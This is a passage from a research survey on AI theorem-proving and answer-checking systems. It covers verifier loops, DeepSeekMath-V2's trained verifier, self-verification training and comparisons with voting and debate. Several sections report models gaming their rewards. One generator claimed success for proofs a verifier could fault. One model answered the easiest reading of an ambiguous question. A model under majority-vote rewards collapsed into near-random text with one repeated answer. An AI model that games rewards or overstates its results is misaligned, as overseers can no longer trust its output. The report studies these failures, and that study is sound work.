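Before the experts read the proofs, Gemini 3 Deep Think checked each one using a fixed prompt and marked it correct, fixable or wrong. If it marked a proof fixable, it had to include a complete corrected version in the same reply. It rejected a proof of Problem 3 from run B. The paper's main text lists Problem 3 as one for which neither run returned a solution, but according to an appendix, Aletheia did return one and this check removed it.

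The check rejected none of the three unsatisfactory proofs in the table. It marked two of them correct and run A's proof of Problem 7 fixable. The model rewrote that proof, but the new version was still critically flawed. The loop above would have sent the rewritten proof back to the verifier, but this final step had no second check. If the rejected proof of Problem 3 was wrong, the check stopped one bad proof out of four.

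The flaw in Problem 7 shows why such errors can go undetected. The argument concerns the Euler characteristic, which for a finite set is the number of points. If a symmetry swaps the points of such a set in pairs and leaves none in place, the number of points must be even. The proof used a version of this reasoning for certain curved spaces without establishing the finiteness conditions it requires. Sun calls the error highly concealed and notes that GPT-5.4 had trouble stating a precise disproof, because counterexamples are hard to find online. A reviser can improve the wording of such a proof without fixing the flaw.

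Run B did solve Problem 7, the hardest for Aletheia as measured by computation. Writing a candidate proof and getting one past the verifier each took about ten times as much computation as for any earlier problem. A book on topology had listed the question as open, but mathematicians had since solved it without publishing the proof. The experts' verdicts, which serve as ground truth here, took some time to settle. Before the deadline, the Google team had guessed that Aletheia's proof of Problem 7 was wrong. In all, the team later changed its assessment of three of the nine proofs it had read by then from these two runs, one of them because of a miscommunication.

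The score also depends on how unanswered problems are counted. *RMA* (2026), in which experts marked FirstProof solutions without knowing which system had written them, counts Aletheia's four unanswered problems as failures when it compares systems problem by problem. This lowers Aletheia's score from six out of six to six out of ten. Both figures are correct, but the first will matter more to a user who has to check the proofs, and the second to one who needs all ten results.

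### OpenAI's attempt, and a second batch

OpenAI tried the same ten problems with an internal model. According to Feng and colleagues, who work for a competitor, OpenAI claimed that its solutions to Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were highly likely to be correct. Readers soon found a flaw in the solution to Problem 2, but experts appear to accept the other five. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, also puts the number at about five.

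Together, the two companies solved eight of the ten problems, though they had only three in common. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its model but didn't disclose how, so its five solutions are not comparable with Aletheia's six. A team at the software company Cursor also produced a proof of Problem 6 without human help, and experts appear to accept it too.

The organisers found in their own tests that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro could already solve Problems 9 and 10 alone. Aletheia's loop therefore added at most four problems to what an ordinary public model could solve. Crediting the loop with all four assumes that Gemini would have failed on them without it.

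The organisers of the first batch set no rules and didn't grade the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal benchmark, for which the organisers tested and graded four systems between March and June 2026. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the others were programs that call public models in several stages. Having the organisers do the testing and grading removes two weaknesses of the first comparison, the undisclosed human help and the companies' role in assessing their own work.

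### How many of 700 Erdős answers survived

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, and a public database lists which ones remain open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia on all 700 that the database listed as open in December 2025. This is the most informative report on Aletheia's reliability, because it counts the failures:

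| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The other 137 of the 200 answers, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed, even though each had passed Aletheia's verifier. On FutureMath Basic, more than 82% of returned answers were right. The Erdős runs used an older and weaker base model, but the difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Suppose the loop ended with a correct proof on 70 of the 700 problems and the verifier accepted 90% of those, giving the observed 63 correct answers. If the verifier also accepted just 22% of the 630 wrong proofs, that would produce the observed 137 flawed answers. A moderately good verifier can therefore still accept mostly wrong answers when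 few candidates are right.

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were useless because they answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Some entries in the database contained transcription errors. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. Feng and colleagues say more generally that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer. A verifier that reads the question the same way will accept the result. A formal proof checker wouldn't catch the mistake either, since the proof is valid for the statement the checker was given.

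Most of the 13 remaining answers were not new either. Nine once seemed to be original solutions, but that number fell to five in the January paper and four in the later general account of Aletheia, as people found earlier solutions in the literature. One supposedly open problem closely resembled a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the proofs. The experts thought none of the four solutions was substantial enough for its own research paper.

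Still, the verifier saved the mathematicians a lot of work by leaving them 212 answers to check from 700 problems. People who were mostly not specialists in the relevant fields cut these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. The team says it couldn't have assessed the results at all without the first filter. Reviewers had to read about 16 answers for each useful one, but without the verifier they would have had to read about 54.

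Like the results from Huang and Yang's pipeline, these results don't separate the contributions of the stages. The two FirstProof runs used different base models but the same overall design, so comparing their results can't isolate what the reviser added. Feng and colleagues also compare Aletheia with Deep Think on the same base model, but that comparison changes the whole system at once. A better test would disable the reviser, so that every rejected proof led to a fresh start, and give the saved computation to the generator. If the results stayed the same, revising proofs would have no advantage over writing new ones.

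### Rethlas and a formal check at the end

Later systems keep the loop but change what it stores and how it checks proofs. Liu, who helped to develop several of them, describes Rethlas as a generator and a verifier that imitate an author and a referee. The generator also revises the proof. It keeps its memory between rounds, including notes on failed approaches, while each verifier starts fresh with only the proof and its references. The loop ends only when the verifier finds no critical errors and no gaps. The system also blocks literature searches in alternate rounds, so that the generator sometimes has to come up with its own ideas.

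On a question about algebraic groups, Rethlas with GPT-5.5 produced a correct proof in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro's web interface gave a wrong one. The correct proof still had a faulty citation because of a rule meant to make proofs easier to check, which requires Rethlas to quote every outside theorem in full. The theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so the agent avoided reproducing the text by citing a survey instead, but the survey's version lacked the part that the proof relied on.

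*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the main paper on Rethlas, adds a second system, Archon, which translates finished proofs into Lean. Together they resolved an open problem in commutative algebra, with Rethlas writing the proof in prose and Archon formalising it. In two further tests, Archon formalised one research-level result without help and another after a one-sentence hint. The generator can therefore work in prose, where it can draw on the whole mathematical literature, and Lean still checks the final proof without relying on a model's judgment.

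### Storing lemmas in Danus and Pharos

Keeping a proof in a single document becomes awkward when it needs hundreds of intermediate results. The generator in Rethlas rereads its whole draft in every round, and two agents can't safely edit the draft at once. Danus, a successor from the same group, stores each verified lemma separately in what Liu calls a fact graph. Each entry contains the lemma's statement, its accepted proof and links to the earlier lemmas it depends on.

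Several agents work on different lemmas at the same time. An agent can use a stored lemma by reading only its statement, which leaves more room for its own task. If someone later finds a mistake in a lemma, the system removes that lemma and everything that depends on it. A coordinating agent plans the work, but only a worker can submit a lemma and only a verifier can accept it.

The group tried Danus on a problem in combinatorics that a colleague had solved but not yet published. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and three runs of Rethlas produced drafts that its verifier rejected. Danus solved the problem in about five days with seven workers. It stored 3,157 lemmas. The main theorem depended on 499 of them, in chains up to 54 lemmas long.

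A store of this kind makes false acceptances more dangerous, because other agents build on them. If each stored lemma had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one error among the 499. At one in a hundred, an error would be almost certain. A bad lemma is easy to remove once someone has found it. Liu lists occasional false acceptances as a limitation of Danus.

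The best division of the work also depends on the model. Danus appeared in July 2026, and by September the group had replaced it with Pharos, which it designed for OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra. Danus workers spent about ten minutes on each small lemma, while Pharos workers spend an hour or two on harder ones. Pharos took just under 20 hours to find a new proof of a known result in algebraic geometry, the Hartshorne conjecture. It stored 273 lemmas and used four of them. Three mathematicians had tried the same problem with GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface and got no solution, even after many rounds of guidance.

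These comparisons are mostly single cases, chosen by the people who built the systems. Liu acknowledges that the notes are biased towards personal experience. The comparisons are also between a model in a web interface and a system that may run for hours or days, so they don't separate the benefit of a better design from that of more computation. They are good evidence that such systems can solve problems that the model failed to solve alone, but they don't show how often.

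### A loop inside the verifier

As generators improved and produced more lemmas, the same research group turned to the judging stage. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces OSVerify, which splits the verifier into two agents. One looks for possible errors, and the other decides whether each is substantial, minor or not real. The first can flag doubtful cases because the second removes its false alarms. The design relies on the finding by Tyen and colleagues that models have more trouble locating an error than dealing with one already pointed out.

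The error finder starts with the whole proof and looks for broad failures, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow or an answer to the wrong question. It then examines smaller and smaller pieces, with the full proof still in view. For these pieces, the prompt tells it not to report that the task is incomplete, because it might otherwise fault a piece just for not being the whole proof.

Liu reports how many invalid proofs OSVerify rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. The tests used a deliberately weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability. One of the three test sets contains 59 invalid and 35 valid FirstProof solutions. These are the shares of invalid proofs that each method rejected:

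| Method | Putnam competition proofs | Hard2Verify | FirstProof solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

A score of 0% means that the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to accept every proof. OSVerify scored much higher, and Liu reports that it also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens. This is one of the few results for these systems that tests a single stage with the others held fixed. But OSVerify still accepted about 42% of the invalid FirstProof solutions at this setting.

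With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other checks missed. Claude and GPT models reviewed a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years, and found nothing wrong in twelve rounds. OSVerify found an error that affected three places in the proof and suggested repairs. It also found a mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed these mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions still held. These cases show what OSVerify can catch, but they don't include a count of false alarms.

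The group has since replaced the ordinary verifier in Rethlas with OSVerify. Liu reports that this version, running on GPT-6 Astra, proved the Manin constant conjecture with no human help, whereas the model alone had needed many rounds of guidance. Because Rethlas and OSVerify were added together, the comparison doesn't show how much the stricter verifier contributed.

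## Training a model to judge, and what it does to its answers

Huang and Yang's pipeline and most of the later proof systems get their verdicts by prompting a finished model. Researchers can also train a model to judge, as SCoRe trains one to revise, and then use its verdicts as rewards when they train it to answer. How much the model can improve this way depends on where the verdicts come from, because an answer key or an expert gives it new information that its own verdicts can't.

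### DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier

Training in mathematical reasoning usually rewards a model when its final answer matches the answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and that many proofs don't end in a number. Models trained this way often declare wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious. The researchers therefore trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

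To train the verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, researchers at DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the proof's faults and gives it a score. Its reward in training was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's.

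This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts scored the proof 0. A verifier that overlooks the division, objects to a valid use of induction and also gives 0 would earn the full reward. A reviser that followed its report would damage the induction and leave the division uncorrected.

Experts therefore graded the verifier's reports as well, and the researchers used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault lowered the verifier's reward even when its score was right. The average grade for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the final grades also came from the meta-verifier,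 and the verifier had just been trained to earn high grades from it, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

### A reward for admitting faults

The verifier's scores then served as rewards for training a generator. When the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

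R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × m × (1 − |s′ − s|).

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verification grade for its written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. These are the rewards when m is 1:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
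| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A false claim of success always lowers the generator's reward, and would probably lower m too. But a better proof gets a higher reward than an honest admission of faults, so the generator does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

"Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier. If the verifier overlooks an error and scores the proof 1, the generator gets the full reward for calling the proof correct and would lose up to 0.24 for pointing out the error.

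### New labels without experts

A generator trained against a fixed verifier will sooner or later produce wrong proofs that the verifier accepts. The verifier then needs new examples with labels, and experts take longer to label them as the errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues automated the work:

1. The verifier writes many separate reports on each new proof.
2. Each report that finds a fault goes through several meta-verifications, which decide by majority whether the fault is real.
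3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault holds up, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. The paper reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figures.

Repetition helps catch subtle errors. If each report has a 10% chance of including a particular flaw, at least one of 16 independent reports will include it about 81% of the time. Sixteen reports also produce more false alarms, which the meta-verifications are meant to remove. As with OSVerify, this works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Training on the resulting labels teaches the verifier to find flaws with one report that it previously needed many reports to find.

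If no report finds a proof's flaw, the procedure labels the proof 1, and training then teaches the verifier to accept more proofs like it.

### The contest results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reports on each. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of its reports and writes a revised proof from every pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs:

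| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant got 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is a far better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, where more than two-thirds of the accepted answers were wrong. But there were only 24 contest problems, and the generator solved most of them. A verifier's acceptances are more reliable when more of the candidates are correct.

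We can learn less about the training method from these results. Huang and Yang's pipeline had already solved five of the six Olympiad problems with prompting alone. All three contests took place before the model's release, and the researchers don't say whether they kept the contest problems out of the training set. They also don't report results for a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed.

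Shao and colleagues also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. But their own verifier marked the answers, and of the three models, only theirs had been trained to score well with that verifier. The results on IMO-ProofBench are more convincing because experts marked them. On the 30 basic problems, the model beat the version of Google's Deep Think that had won Olympiad gold, and it was competitive with that version on the 30 advanced ones.

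### Practising one skill and testing the other

DeepSeek trained one model both to answer and to judge, so its results can't show whether practice in judging alone improves answering. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained each skill alone in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (ICML 2026). They used three Qwen2.5 models and about 17,000 competition problems with known answers.

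The researchers trained one copy of each model to answer problems, rewarding it when its answer matched the answer key. Another copy also wrote answers, but they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether those answers matched the key. They gave this copy equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, so that it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. They also dropped problems on which all its answers were wrong. They trained both copies for 1,000 steps.

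The first two columns of numbers below give average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The other three show how often the models correctly judged solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Answers, after practice in answering | Answers, after practice in judging | Verdicts, untrained | Verdicts, after practice in answering | Verdicts, after practice in judging |
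|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training a model to judge made its answers about as accurate as training it to answer did. In the two smaller models, training to answer had little effect on judging or made it worse. The 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers during training showed the same pattern.

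The paper claims that learning to answer doesn't teach a model to judge, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the smaller models. Training the 7B model to answer improved its verdicts by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge. The paper also doesn't give the share of correct solutions in this test, so we can't compare the verdicts with those of a verifier that accepts everything.

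The answering results also lack a baseline, because the comparison doesn't include the untrained models. Another test gives some idea of the size of the improvement, and the gains there were modest. When the 1.5B model voted among 32 answers, practice in judging raised its accuracy on the MATH500 test from 52.2% to 55.2%, and on three other tests by 0 to 3.4 points.

Models trained to judge wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens, compared with 4,458 when it was trained to answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues think it had learned to check its work only where an error was likely. As evidence, they report that when models were given partial solutions containing planted mistakes, the model trained to judge recovered more often than the other two versions. But part of the difference in length may be because training to answer made solutions longer.

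When the three models alternated between practice in answering and practice in judging, their average scores were 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. All three scored higher than with answering practice only, but the 3B model scored no higher than with judging practice only.

### One capability or two?

These results suggest that judging and answering are separate but related abilities. A model can get better at answering while its verdicts stay the same or get worse, but practice in judging also improved answers.

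Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, which may help explain the carry-over. If these models did the same, practice in judging was partly practice in solving, though the reward was for the verdict. Both kinds of training also took their labels from the answer key, so the model trained to judge was still learning which answers were right.

If this explanation is right, training a model to judge should do little for its answers on problems where it can judge without solving. This fits the results of Razin and colleagues, whose implicit reward model for Hamiltonian cycles judged almost perfectly but generated no correct cycle. However, that model learned from pairs of answers, without writing out any reasoning, so the experiment differs from Chen, Wang and colleagues' in several ways. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics problems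 and models with up to seven billion parameters, so it's unclear whether their result holds for planning problems or much larger models.

### Sharpening

A model can also train on answers that it approves itself, without an answer key or an expert to check them. The model can't create information that it doesn't already contain, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that this training helps by bringing out knowledge that the model has but can't easily use.

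Their main example of hidden knowledge is the model's most probable response. A model can easily compute the probability of any response it is shown, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case. Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. After A, the next token is C or D with equal probability, so AC and AD each have a probability of 30%. After B, the next token is always E, so BE has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely token at each step starts with A and misses BE. Sampling many responses and comparing their probabilities would find BE.

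Huang, Block and colleagues use the term *sharpening* for any process that shifts a model towards the responses it rates highest. One method is to draw N responses to each prompt, keep the one with the best rating and train the model to produce it. This moves the sampling and rating of best-of-N into training, so the trained model can give a similar answer in one attempt.

In the reinforcement-learning version, if the rating is the logarithm of a response's probability, ideal training raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β means stronger sharpening. With β at 0.1, the power is 11, and three responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% move to about 92%, 4% and 4%. The training contains no information about which response is correct. Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to about 92% if the first response is correct, and falls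 from 30% to about 4% if one of the others is.

So sharpening helps only to the extent that a model's preferred responses tend to be correct. They often were in experiments with seven models and six tasks, where choosing the most probable of 50 responses often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Training on the chosen responses also improved the models it was tried on.

The best response also has to turn up among the samples. If its probability is 1%, it appears about once in 100 samples, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 300. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs more samples as the average of 1/π(y\*|x) grows, where y\* is the most probable response to prompt x. Reinforcement learning that actively explores unusual responses can avoid this limit, but only under further assumptions about the model.

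### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Even if one round of training on approved answers improves a model, more rounds may not keep improving it. Song and colleagues tried repeated rounds and found that the generation-verification gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three.

The verifier from the start of the report, which raised accuracy from 60% to 84%, shows why. Suppose training makes the generator produce only answers like the ones this verifier accepted. If the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, it now accepts everything, including the 16% that are wrong, so the gap is zero after one round. If its errors were random and independent instead, filtering a second time would raise accuracy to about 95%. Two or three useful rounds suggest that the errors are partly repeated and partly independent.

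A gap of zero therefore means only that the model can't recognise any mistakes it still makes.

Song and colleagues also found that pass@k fell at large k, so the model could no longer solve some problems that it used to solve when given many attempts. For example, a model might solve one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time. Training might raise the first figure to 95% but lower the second to 0.1%, because the model usually approves a wrong answer on the second problem. Average accuracy would rise from 32.5% to about 48%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 100 attempts would fall from over 99% to about 10%. This matters for any system that samples many candidates and passes them to a better verifier, since the correct ones may no longer be among them.

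### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Shafayat and colleagues rewarded answers based on a vote among the model's answers instead of the model's verdict. At each step of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems and earned a reward for every answer that matched the most common one for that problem. They compared this with ordinary training on the answer key, using three sets of training problems and testing on problems from other competitions.

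On two of the sets, training with voting did about as well as training with the key. On the third and hardest, the same set of about 17,000 problems that Chen, Wang and colleagues used, accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked after about 400–600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained with the key, and then collapsed. On each set, the model trained with voting was about twice as accurate at its peak as before training.

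The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because 32 identical answers always agree with the majority. Answering correctly also produces agreement, but is more difficult on hard problems.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several ways to prevent the collapse:

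- Stopping early worked well, and holding out 1% of the problems with known answers was enough to find the right moment. This brings back a small amount of outside information.
- Taking the majority answers from the original model, and keeping them fixed, made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. An identical answer to every problem no longer earns a reward, but the model also can't benefit from better votes as it improves.
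- Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. It worked even when the researchers chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which requires no key.

Training on a test set of only 30 problems didn't cause a collapse either. The model soon gave the same answer to each problem all 32 times, so every answer to that problem earned the same reward and the model had nothing further to learn from them.

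The problem also occurs with rewards other than voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended mainly on the model's initial tendencies, in particular whether it was confident about the right answers, and less on engineering choices. From a theoretical analysis, they conclude that all these rewards sharpen what the model already prefers.

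For tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, He and colleagues also tried rewards from self-verification. Accuracy kept improving without the same collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. On such tasks, a check can reject an answer the model strongly prefers, which a vote among its own answers can't do.

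## Whether separate stages beat sampling more answers at the same cost

Judging or revising an answer uses compute that could have generated another one. A fair test therefore gives the same amount of compute to a system with separate stages and to one that only samples more answers. For example, it would compare a system that answers, reviews and rewrites with one that generates three answers and takes a vote.

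### Three ways to spend twelve calls

Suppose a system can make 12 calls on a problem, and a verdict costs as much as a candidate. The generator is right 40% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent. The system could take a vote among 12 candidates. It could also generate fewer candidates and return the one with the most acceptances, choosing at random between ties. These are its chances of returning the correct answer:

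| Use of the 12 calls | If all wrong answers differ | If all wrong answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| 12 candidates and a vote | 98% | 25% |
| 6 candidates, 1 verdict each | 74% | 74% |
| 3 candidates, 3 verdicts each | 76% | 76% |

When the wrong answers all differ, the correct one needs only two votes to win. If the generator keeps making the same mistake, that mistake gets about 60% of the votes and usually wins. The verifier does equally well in both cases because it judges each candidate separately. But if it always accepted the repeated mistake, both of its figures in the last column would fall below 40%, worse than a single unchecked answer.

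Adding more verdicts soon stops helping. In the last row, the three candidates include a correct one only 78% of the time, so even a perfect verifier could add just two points.

### Voting and written verdicts

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with verifiers that write out their reasoning. They measured the cost of S candidates with V verdicts each as

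C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a verdict divided by the length of a solution. Their trained verifiers could write twice as many tokens as the generator, so they set λ to 2. With 32 verdicts per candidate, 16 candidates then cost as much as 1,040 candidates with no verdicts.

On high-school competition problems from the MATH collection, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 verdicts per candidate matched voting with a quarter as many candidates. This makes verification look efficient, but only because it leaves out the cost of the verdicts. With that cost included, verification needed eight times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy. The other models also needed more:

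| Generator and test | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed to beat voting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for a gain of 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for a gain of 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for a gain of 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for a gain of 2.5% |

QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and AIME is a harder mathematics competition. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5% amounts to less than one problem.

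Verification eventually beats voting because voting stops improving. For Llama-3.1-8B, voting levelled off at around 128 candidates, by which point it had mostly settled on the model's most common answer, whether or not it was correct. The verifier helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where it beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide compute between generating candidates and checking them as the total compute, C, grows. The best number of candidates rose in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per candidate to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many candidates and check each about 2.5 times as often.

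A trained scorer that returns only a number takes much less compute than a verifier that writes out its checks. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. Scoring all 32 with a small trained model added 2% to the compute. Having a large verifier write one check of each solution would have added over 150%.

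Choosing the highest-scoring solution was less accurate than voting (60.8% compared with 66.6%), but combining the scores with the vote raised accuracy to about 69%. One way to combine them is to add up the scores for each answer. In the gift-bag example, the three $18 answers had scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 1.5, so $18 would still beat the correct answer, $24, which scored 0.8. Another method averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers. With the settings in the paper, $18 would get about 0.30 and $24 about 0.40, so the system would return $24.

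Montgomery and colleagues found that written verdicts outperformed these combinations only once the budget was slightly larger than that needed to generate 32 solutions. At that budget, the best arrangement used two written verdicts per solution.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that *Self-Refine* and a similar method called Reflexion also did worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. A verifier can improve on a majority vote only by overriding it, so the paper also examines the cases where the two disagreed. On GSM8K, the 7B model's verifier overrode the majority on 8 of 150 questions. When exactly one of the two choices was correct, it was the verifier's choice only 20% of the time. On harder problems the figure was 33%, still well below the 50% needed to match the vote's accuracy. The models were small and had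 no special training in judging, and the counts are low, but the same check would be easy to run on a larger model.

### Debate and voting

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K in 2023, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time.

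| Responses used | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Earlier work compared debate with a vote among three answers, and debate is slightly more accurate in that comparison. It is less accurate than a vote when both use the same number of responses. The second round of debate used three more responses without improving accuracy.

Newer results show a smaller gap between the two methods. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, had 23 open models give nine responses per question, either as three agents debating over three rounds or as nine separate answers followed by a vote. On GSM8K, debate scored 91.2% and voting 91.0%. On CommonSenseQA, debate scored 78.3% and voting 80.6%. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers.

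Ferreira and colleagues noticed that long debate transcripts were overflowing the models' context windows. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to roughly level with it. Some older comparisons may have the same fault.

But equal numbers of responses still favour debate, because the agents have to read one another's answers. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would cost as much as a debate between K agents over T rounds:

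KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

Here r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, and each agent reads only the previous round. With three agents, three rounds and r at one half, the debate produces nine answers but uses as many tokens as 15 independent ones. It uses more if the agents reread the whole transcript.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with several sampled answers instead. In the other 70, the system kept its advantage, though the sampled answers sometimes cost less than the system did.

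In theory, debate should help little when every agent starts with the same question, because their messages then contain no evidence about the answer that wasn't already in the question. Debate can still help by giving the model more computation, but so can sampling more answers. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate and voting differed by at most 0.7 points across six token budgets.

### Proofs and other answers that can't be counted

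Voting doesn't suit proofs or essays. Correct proofs of the same theorem may not share a single sentence, and a wrong proof ends by stating the same theorem as a correct one. A system that samples many proofs therefore needs some kind of judge to choose between them, so the fair comparison is between different ways of judging and revising.

A model can compare proofs in pairs. *V1* (2026) reports that this beat scoring answers one at a time with the same total number of calls. Comparing every pair among 256 proofs would take 32,640 comparisons, but a knockout tournament takes only 255. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) recommends combining a knockout with separate verdicts on the proofs. In a preliminary experiment, this method picked a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra compute never did.

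The strongest evidence for a full loop at similar compute comes from Feng and colleagues, who compared Aletheia with Deep Think. On the 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%, which was higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at every level of compute they tested, including levels above Aletheia's own. Aletheia also did better on the PhD-level exercises, although it left more than 40% of them unanswered.

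The budgets were only roughly equal. Feng and colleagues say they couldn't precisely control Aletheia's total compute, since the loop runs longer on some problems than on others. They also ran Deep Think only once per problem at each level. A closer test would use the same number of tokens to generate independent proofs, then use one more call to read them all and choose or combine them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this baseline for free-form answers.

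Improving the model can save far more compute than rearranging the calls to it. The January 2026 version of Deep Think reached the same score on the Olympiad problems as the July 2025 version with about a hundredth of the compute.

### A small generator with a large verifier

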